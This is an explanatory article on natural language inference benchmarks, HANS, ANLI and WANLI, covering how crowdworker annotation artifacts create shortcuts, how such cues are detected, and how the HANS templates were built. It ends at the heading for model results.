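# Adversarial test sets for natural language inference: HANS, ANLI and WANLI

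## Natural language inference, shortcuts and three kinds of adversarial test

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise, which it has to take as true, and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that, given the premise, the hypothesis is true, contradiction means that it is false, and neutral means that the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. Some papers call the same task recognising textual entailment. In the second half of the 2010s, NLI became a popular way to measure how well software understands language. In 2018, several research groups found that models could do well on the standard NLI tests partly by using superficial features of the examples. Researchers responded by building datasets that include HANS (2019), ANLI (2019) and WANLI (2022).

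Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave the people who wrote their examples instructions that used a premise and three hypotheses to show how the labels work. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

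These labels follow everyday judgement more than formal logic. Two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch, so the third pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a pair of sentences about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there may have been two. They reduced this ambiguity, but did not fully remove it, by using photo captions as premises and asking for hypotheses that describe the same photo.

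NLI appealed to researchers because it seemed to test understanding on its own. Translation and dialogue also require a system to produce fluent text or keep track of a long exchange, so it is hard to tell what caused a good or bad result. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that NLI requires no difficult machine learning beyond working out what the sentences mean. This is true only if a system can't get the labels right without working out the meaning.

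### The standard datasets and how models learn from them

Before 2015 the main NLI datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network well. That year Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false.

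Captions mostly describe concrete scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to widen the range. It has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include fiction, travel guides, telephone conversations and government reports. Workers followed nearly the same procedure as for SNLI, writing one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect for each premise. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

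In both datasets, workers were given a label and had to write a sentence to fit it. MNLI's 387 workers completed more than 1,100 pairs each on average, and people who have to write false sentences repeatedly fall into habits. Adding "not" is a quick way to make a sentence false, for example, and "not" appears often in the contradictions of standard NLI training sets. A surface feature that correlates with the label is called a cue, and a cue that results from how the writers had to work is called an annotation artifact.

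The models that researchers ran on these datasets in 2019 mostly descended from BERT, a Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained in two steps. Pre-training uses ordinary text without any labels. The procedure hides some of the words, and the model learns to fill them in from the words on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage follows another in the original text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis go in as a single sequence with a separator between them, and the model turns the whole sequence into one list of numbers, C. A new output layer, W, converts that list into a probability for each label:

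probabilities = softmax(C Wᵀ)

W has one row per label, so it adds only 3 × 1,024 weights to the 340 million in the larger version of BERT. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, old and new, to make the correct labels of the training pairs more probable. Devlin and colleagues went through the training pairs three times and got 86.7% accuracy on the matched half of MNLI's test set and 85.9% on the mismatched half. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design and fine-tuning procedure but pre-trained the model for much longer, on about ten times as much text. The resulting model set a new record on MNLI.

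Evaluators of current large language models usually skip fine-tuning. They put the pair and the possible answers into a prompt, often after a few solved examples, and take the answer that the model assigns the highest probability (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024, *Lost in Inference*).

### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Fine-tuning doesn't specify which features of a sentence pair a model should rely on. It favours whatever gets the training labels right, and a cue may do that about as well as the meaning does. A shortcut is a rule that uses a cue instead of the inference the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more generally, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

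They give a simple demonstration with pictures. In their training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A small network learned to tell the two apart and did well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location. The first test could not reveal this, since location still predicted the shape in those images.

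Language data can have the same problem. Suppose workers write 15,000 pairs, 5,000 for each label, and the word "not" appears in 60% of the contradiction hypotheses and 5% of the others. A random split puts 12,000 pairs into the training set and 3,000 into the test set. Ignoring chance variation, 2,800 training hypotheses contain "not", of which 2,400 are contradictions, and 700 test hypotheses contain it, of which 600 are contradictions. The rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction" is therefore right about 86% of the time when it applies, in both sets.

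Two models can get the same score on this test set in different ways. Model A applies the rule to the 700 pairs with "not" and gets 600 right. It draws the proper inference on the other 2,300 and gets 90% of them right, for a total of 600 + 2,070 = 2,670 out of 3,000, or 89%. Model B never uses the rule and gets 89% of the pairs right, whether or not they have a "not". More test pairs from the same workers would not help tell the models apart, because they would only measure the same 89% more precisely.

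A test set in which "not" is no longer associated with one label would help. It might contain 900 new pairs, all with "not" in the hypothesis, 300 for each label. Model A would answer "contradiction" every time and get 300 right, or 33%. Model B would get about 800 right, or 89%, assuming the new pairs are no harder than the old ones.

The same reasoning applies to other classification tasks. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which covers fake news and sarcasm detection, recommends testing on at least one further dataset because a random split leaves the shortcut equally common in the training and test data. This helps only if the further dataset doesn't contain the same shortcut. MNLI's mismatched half doesn't meet that condition, because only the sources of its premises are new. Its hypotheses were written for the same project under very similar instructions, so they reflect the same habits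 among the workers. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone, and it scored 62.0% on both the matched and the mismatched development data, where guessing would get about a third.

Cues like these still affect what MNLI can measure. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from the test pairs and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy various systems kept. A fine-tuned RoBERTa and the large language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of it on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. With the nouns left in, however, all eight language models got 93–98% right on new pairs that the researchers had designed to avoid the best-known cues, which suggests that the models can do the inference. Most of those pairs had a label from only one volunteer, so the exact figures are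 uncertain. The most likely explanation is that the models can often solve an MNLI pair either by inference or by using cues, and an MNLI score does not show which they did.

### Three senses of "adversarial"

HANS, ANLI and WANLI each depart from the usual way of collecting examples. The word "adversarial" means something different for each, and it hardly fits WANLI.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models rely on rules that its makers specified in advance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words, and they named two narrower versions of this rule. They generated sentence pairs from templates, without using a model, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of the templates. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The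 doctor paid the actor", though every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. Because HANS tests a specific hypothesis about models, a failure is fairly easy to interpret, but HANS can only expose rules that its makers thought of.

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) consists of examples that people wrote to fool a model. Nie and colleagues gave workers a short passage and a target label and asked them for a hypothesis that the model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again. Other people then checked whether the successful attempts had the target label. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model for workers to try to fool. Because nobody had to guess the models' weaknesses in advance, this method can find ones that nobody suspected. However, the examples depend on the particular models used to collect them, and a wrong answer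 does not by itself point to a particular shortcut.

WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI) uses a model to choose which kinds of examples to produce more of. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on MNLI and recorded the probability it gave the correct label after each pass through the data. They took the quarter of pairs for which this probability varied most and had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, write new pairs that followed the same patterns. For example, one MNLI pair equates a 5 percent chance that a part is free of defects with a 95 percent chance that it has one, and GPT-3 wrote a similar pair about 1 percent of seats being vacant and 99 percent being occupied. Human workers then labelled the new pairs that passed an automatic filter, and could revise them.

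A WANLI pair never has to make the model fail. Liu and colleagues call their approach "collaborative, rather than adversarial", meaning that people and the language model work together on the examples. They offer WANLI mainly as training data. It has its own test set, but the main evidence in its favour is how models perform on other test sets after training on it.

| | HANS | ANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
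| Date | February 2019 | October 2019 | January 2022 |
| Who writes | Templates designed by the researchers | Crowdworkers | GPT-3, with optional revision by crowdworkers |
| Who labels | The template fixes the label | The writer works to a set label; two or three other people check the examples that fooled the model | Two crowdworkers per example |
| Adversary or reference model | None; the target is a stated rule | BERT-Large in round 1, groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3 | RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI (reference only) |
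| Size | 30,000 test examples | 162,865 training, 3,200 development, 3,200 test | 102,885 training, 5,000 test |
| Labels | Entailment, non-entailment | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| Intended use | Finding out whether a model uses particular shortcuts | A benchmark that current models fail and that further rounds can renew; also training data | Chiefly training data |

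HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment because the line between them was often unclear for the sentences in HANS. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy on HANS but 33% on ANLI's balanced test set, so accuracies on the two should not be compared directly.

None of the three datasets was built as a direct replacement for the one before it. Madaan and colleagues describe HANS and ANLI together as adversarial benchmarks that appeared once scores on MNLI had begun to level off. This description fits ANLI well, since Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would last longer than its predecessors, but it fits HANS less well. McCoy and colleagues were asking whether a high MNLI score meant what people took it to mean, a question that would have arisen even if scores had still been rising. Nie and colleagues,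 who released ANLI eight months later, cite HANS as one of several pieces of evidence that models exploit patterns in the data, but they do not suggest that HANS needed replacing.

WANLI has the closest ties to MNLI, which supplied its starting examples and which it is meant to improve on as training data. Liu and colleagues objected that an estimated 58% of ANLI's examples require outside knowledge or additional facts, which is arguably separate from understanding what a sentence entails. They still used both HANS and ANLI to test whether training on WANLI had improved a model.

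## Finding superficial cues in an existing dataset

The simplest way to look for cues in an NLI dataset is to train a classifier on only the hypotheses, without their premises. Researchers call this a hypothesis-only baseline. A label describes how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict it. For example, "A man is asleep" could follow from one premise and contradict another. If the baseline's accuracy beats the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, the hypotheses contain cues.

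In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI it got 53.9% right on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

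In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They trained InferSent, a neural network for NLI that reads the words in order, on the hypotheses alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent on each test set, except for MNLI, where the figures are for the matched development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority rate |
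|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labelled existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
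| SPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Automatic conversion from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the majority rate on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%). Relative to the majority rate, its gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a label.

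A gain can have causes other than careless writing. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, and readers can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. In FN+, which replaces words with supposed paraphrases, the cue seems to be grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and found that 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

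A dataset can still contain superficial cues when a hypothesis-only classifier scores at the majority rate, because the result depends on the classifier. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on MNLI's hypotheses reached 62%, well above fastText and InferSent. No hypothesis-only model can detect a cue that involves both sentences, such as the number of words the premise and hypothesis share.

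### Counting words against labels

A hypothesis-only score measures how useful the cues are without identifying them. To find individual words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of examples that have both the word and the label. The denominator is what that share would be if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero when the word and the label are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance.

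For example, the invented training set from the previous section has 12,000 pairs, 4,000 for each label. The word "not" appears in 2,400 contradiction hypotheses and in 200 hypotheses for each of the other labels. For "not" and contradiction, p(word, label) is 2,400 / 12,000 = 0.2, p(word) is 2,800 / 12,000 = 0.233 and p(label) is 1/3. The product of p(word) and p(label) is 0.078, so the ratio is 0.2 / 0.078 = 2.57, and its natural logarithm is 0.94.

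This measure can give rare words high scores on little evidence. Suppose "yodelling" appears in only three hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Its PMI is log 3 = 1.10, higher than that of "not". Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count. "Yodelling" then has counts of 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.02, while the PMI of "not" falls only to 0.88. Poliak and colleagues instead used the share of a word's examples that have a given label, and left out words that appeared fewer than five times. When the labels are equally common, this share and the unsmoothed PMI rank words identically.

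Adding 100 and requiring five appearances are both arbitrary choices. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced them with a significance test. They start from the assumption that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, so each of SNLI's three labels should account for a third of any word's examples. For a word that appears n times and has a given label in a share p̂ of them, they calculate

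z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n), with p₀ = 1/3

The denominator is the amount by which the share would typically vary by chance, and it shrinks as the word becomes more frequent. Testing thousands of words would produce many false alarms at the usual threshold, so Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by SNLI's 28,000 distinct words. That means z has to exceed about 5. Here are the results for the two words above and for an invented common word that leans slightly towards neutral:

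| Word | Hypotheses with the word | Share with the label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 2,800 | 86% contradiction | 0.94 | 0.88 | 58.8 |
| "yodelling" | 3 | 100% contradiction | 1.10 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| "for" | 3,000 | 40% neutral | 0.18 | 0.17 | 7.7 |

Gardner and colleagues found that many more words in SNLI violated their assumption than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words with the strongest evidence for neutral were "for" and "to", and the word with the strongest evidence for entailment was "there". "For" would be far down any list ranked by PMI, but their test easily detects it.

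Gardner and colleagues then tested whether such mild cues affect models. They fed single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Single words are very strange inputs for an NLI model, as the researchers acknowledge, so this is only weak evidence about how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

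Their analysis also explains why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a writer for a two-label task thinks of examples without bias, but discards a fraction r of those that combine a certain word with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the probability of the favoured label is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, that is 67%, however many examples the writer produces. A larger dataset just makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

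### How the writing task produces cues

The words that Gururangan and colleagues found suggest how workers went about writing hypotheses:

- Entailment: "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "some", "at least", "various". Workers replaced a dog with an animal, a guitar with an instrument and an exact number with a vague one, since a more general statement is safely true.
- Neutral: "tall", "sad", "popular", "first", "favorite", "because". Workers added a plausible detail, cause or purpose that the premise doesn't mention.
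- Contradiction: "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing", "sleeping", "naked", "cat". Workers negated something or described an incompatible state. Someone who is asleep is not doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the photos show dogs.

SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of entailment mentions "animals outdoors", and their neutral example ends with a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise. About 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

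If the task causes the cues, changing the writer should not remove them. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested this by giving SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral, each of which wrote new hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. A hypothesis-only BERT got 72% on comparable human-written data, but 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. Wrong labels don't explain GPT-4's result, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of its labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than for SNLI itself.

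The models seem to repeat the same patterns as human writers, but more rigidly. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human-written ones. Some cues came straight from the prompt. The words "sitting" and "couch" appear in the instructions' example of a contradiction, and they became signs of contradiction in Mistral's data.

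### Early tests that used the cues

To see how models did without the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of the three NLI models they tried scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On the matched half of MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. That is probably right, but some of the gap may have other causes, since the hard pairs could also be more difficult to reason about or more likely to be mislabeled.

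*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) divided the pairs more strictly, using phrases. In SNLI, for example, 97.5% of the hypotheses that contain "dog", any one word and then "sleeping" are contradictions. A pair counted as easy if all such phrases in its hypothesis pointed to the correct label, and as hard if they all pointed to other labels. InferSent got 97.2% of the easy pairs and 58.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 38 points. RoBERTa got 98.9% and 75.8% right, which still left a gap of 23 points.

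Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the easy pairs from the training data to remove superficial cues can create new ones. If all contradictions with the word "no" are gone, "no" becomes a sign that the label is entailment or neutral.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) made new test pairs in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, starting from 100 mistakes that a leading model had made on MNLI's matched development set. They attributed 29% of these mistakes to word overlap and 13% to negation words. To test the effect of negation words, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%.

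Negation accounts for only a small part of that fall. Naik and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, and this alone brought the model down to 47.2%. Only the remaining 8 points or so can be due to negation. Across the six models tested, the difference between the two additions was 3 to 10 points. Most of the fall came from having odd extra words at the end. Human annotators coped well with these words, and their labels matched the intended ones 91% of the time for the "true is true" pairs.

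The test set in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) looks more natural. They made each hypothesis by replacing a single word in a premise from SNLI's training set. For example, a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. Three workers checked each pair. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% for SNLI, but three neural models trained on SNLI scored 22 to 33 points lower than on SNLI's own test set.

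One of these models, ESIM, got 99.7% of the pairs right when the new word was a synonym and the label was entailment. It got 25.4% right when the new word was a different country and the label was contradiction. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models did well on synonyms only because the two sentences shared nearly all their words. Missing knowledge also contributed to the errors. ESIM got 98.5% of the contradictions right if its training data had at least 100 contradictions with the same two words, and 40.2% if it had none.

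### Whether a full model uses the cue

A hypothesis-only baseline has to use cues, but the model that people want to evaluate is also given the premise and might learn to use both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 300 SNLI pairs that simple models had got right, most likely by using cues. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

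A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get most of the new pairs wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of them right, averaged over the six possible changes of label, so it used the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore the premise but does not prove that they do.

However, RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and its results on the new pairs were uneven. It got 90% right when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. This may be because hypotheses written to be neutral contain added details, which the model still treated as a sign of neutral even when the new premise confirmed them. There were only 50 pairs for each change, so the exact figures are uncertain.

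Rewriting premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". They tested 15 models on ten datasets for four tasks, including MNLI and WANLI, and found that how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Adding more solved examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer when the premise was swapped.

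Unlike word counts, these experiments are causal checks, because they change one thing and observe whether the model's answer changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the change should not affect the answer, from sensitivity tests, in which a small change should reverse it. Adding "and false is not true" is an invariance test, and Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises are a sensitivity test.

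Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of food reviews to show that a word's correlation with sentiment can differ from its effect on sentiment. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" correlates with praise, although swapping it for another food would not change a review's sentiment. Conversely, if "isn't" is equally common in good and bad reviews, it doesn't correlate with sentiment, but adding it to a review can turn praise into criticism. In this model, at least one part of the sentence correlates with sentiment unless several proportions are exactly balanced, which is very unlikely in real language. So Gardner and colleagues' test will flag many words in any large dataset, and Eisenstein argues that someone who knows the task has to decide which of them matter.

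The word "not" is a difficult case for NLI. Its strong link with contradiction comes from workers' habits, but adding it to a hypothesis can also change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which a good model can't ignore because the label depends on them, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant features.

### Automated discovery and verification

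Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the causal check. They showed a language model 5,000 MNLI training pairs without labels and asked it for surface patterns, each with a line of code to test whether a pair has the pattern. The model proposed 625 patterns. They removed duplicates and faulty code, kept the patterns whose correlation with a label in one part of the data also held in another, and selected the top ten. These included shared words for entailment, negation words for contradiction and a long hypothesis for neutral.

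For the causal check, GPT-4o made small edits to pairs to remove the pattern while keeping their label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the label. In a sample of 100 edited pairs, 94 had kept their label. A pattern counted as verified if removing it made the classifier significantly less confident in the associated label. By this standard, BERT-base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base used six. The three patterns they differed on were all combinations of words associated with contradiction.

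The pattern with the strongest correlation has "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, but neither model passed the threshold for it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. However, they had only 27 usable edited pairs for this pattern, too few for a reliable conclusion, and the average shift was 7.4 percentage points, close to the 7.9 for ordinary negation words. The results for film reviews are better evidence for their claim. In those reviews, the search found words like "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect, and none of the 13 patterns they could test passed the causal check.

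The method can only find patterns that fit in a line of code. The edits also often remove several patterns together, so the measured effect of each one is an upper limit. The patterns it found in MNLI were mostly known already, which suggests the method is accurate but doesn't show how well it would work on a dataset that nobody has studied, since the language model's training data may well have included descriptions of MNLI's cues.

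In MNLI, the largest effects came from three patterns that measure how many words the premise and hypothesis share. Removing them lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. HANS targets the same cue, so Ravuru and Srivastava used it to test whether they could make the models rely less on the patterns. Their most successful method for BERT-base trains a small second model to predict labels from the patterns alone, so that the main model gains less from learning them. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. After ordinary training, BERT-base scored about 52.4% on HANS, barely better than guessing. With the new method, it averaged 65.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and its accuracy on MNLI's matched pairs stayed within 1.2 points of its earlier level. RoBERTa-base, which started at 74.5%, gained about 4 points.

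## Writing test sentences against a suspected shortcut: HANS

The methods in the previous section start from a dataset and look for any cues it contains. HANS instead starts from the suspected word-overlap rule and its two narrower versions. McCoy and colleagues call these rules heuristics:

- Lexical overlap heuristic: assume that a premise entails every hypothesis made up of the premise's words, in any order.
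- Subsequence heuristic: assume that a premise entails every unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent heuristic: assume that a premise entails every complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

Each heuristic gives the right answer for some pairs and the wrong one for others.

| Heuristic | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
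| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The judges heard the actors resigned." / "The judges heard the actors." |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." / "The judges shouted." | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

The three heuristics are nested. "The judges shouted" is a clause in its premise, "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted". That makes it an unbroken run of the premise's words as well, so all three heuristics apply. "The judges heard the actors" is an unbroken run in "The judges heard the actors resigned", but it isn't a grammatical unit there because "the actors" is the subject of "resigned", so only the subsequence and overlap heuristics apply. "The lawyer visited the doctors" rearranges the words of its premise, so only the overlap heuristic applies.

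### Why MNLI encourages the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies. In the table, the overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
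| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

These pairs make up 0.6% of the 392,702 in the training set, so a model that follows the heuristics loses almost no accuracy on an ordinary test set. If MNLI's test pairs have the same mix, the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer for about 7 in every 10,000. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 contradicting pairs instead of 261, presumably because they matched words differently, but 727 is still less than 0.2% of the training set.

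About half of the 261 pairs (133) are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic because the premise has a negation word that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the heuristic and still get these pairs right if it learns to answer "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation word. With this exception, the heuristic is right for 2,158 of the other 2,286 pairs, or 94%.

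Some evidence suggests that models do learn this exception. In a pilot study for HANS, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) tested five neural networks on 88 pairs like "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The networks shared a basic design but differed in pre-training, and all were trained for NLI on MNLI. They got between 3% and 24% of the pairs right. Most of their correct answers were for pairs with a negation word only in the premise, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 3% when McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words.

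The other 128 pairs are harder to dismiss. In one, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues thought such pairs were too rare to stop a model from learning the heuristics. Since MNLI covers many genres, they also suspected that the scarcity comes from how crowdworkers write examples, and that any NLI dataset collected this way would have the same gap.

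### Building the sentence pairs

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues chose ten constructions, which they call subcases. The heuristic gives the right answer for five of them and the wrong answer for the other five. They generated 1,000 pairs per subcase, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. To keep the heuristics separate, they ensured that no overlap pair was also a subsequence or constituent pair, and that no subsequence pair was also a constituent pair.

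The generator code, *templates.py*, shows how a pair comes about. Its simplest template is for the subject-object swap and has six numbered slots:

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed words | the | any noun | any transitive verb | the | any noun | . |
| Random choice | the | senators | mentioned | the | artist | . |

The slots in their original order give the premise, "The senators mentioned the artist." The hypothesis takes the slots in the order 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 5, which gives "The artist mentioned the senators." Every pair from this template has the label non-entailment, so nobody has to label the pairs individually. With 16 occupations, each in the singular and plural, and 16 transitive verbs, this template alone can produce about 16,000 premises.

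Most subcases have several versions. The subcase for prepositional phrases has six, for instance, because the phrase can modify the subject or the object and the hypothesis can combine the nouns in different ways. The subcase for relative clauses has twelve.

An error in a template is repeated in the sentences generated from it. In the published code, one of the twelve versions of the relative-clause template puts "the" twice in a row in the hypothesis. Unless a later step removes these sentences, about 83 of every 1,000 pairs in that subcase will contain the mistake. Anyone who builds a test like this should read a few sentences from every version of every template.

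McCoy and colleagues used templates partly to control plausibility. Swapping the nouns in ordinary sentences would have produced pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student". A model could reject the second sentence because books don't read, without comparing it to the first. In the core vocabulary of HANS, every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb and as the object of every transitive verb, so plausibility doesn't help a model distinguish "The judge thanked the actor" from "The actor thanked the judge".

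They also wanted to avoid testing grammar that a model had had no chance to learn. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model has to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". So they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each pattern a template needs.

### Turning three labels into two

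Models trained on MNLI choose between three labels, but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment. If the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the pair is strictly speaking neutral, since the two could have helped each other. But the premise suggests that the help went one way, so MNLI's workers might have called the pair a contradiction. HANS labels it non-entailment, which covers both neutral and contradiction.

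McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable label and changed it to non-entailment if it was contradiction or neutral. They could instead have added the probabilities of contradiction and neutral. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the first method counts the answer as entailment and the second as non-entailment. In practice the choice made little difference, because the models almost always gave one label more than half the probability. Merging neutral and contradiction in the training data also gave similar results.

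### Results for four models

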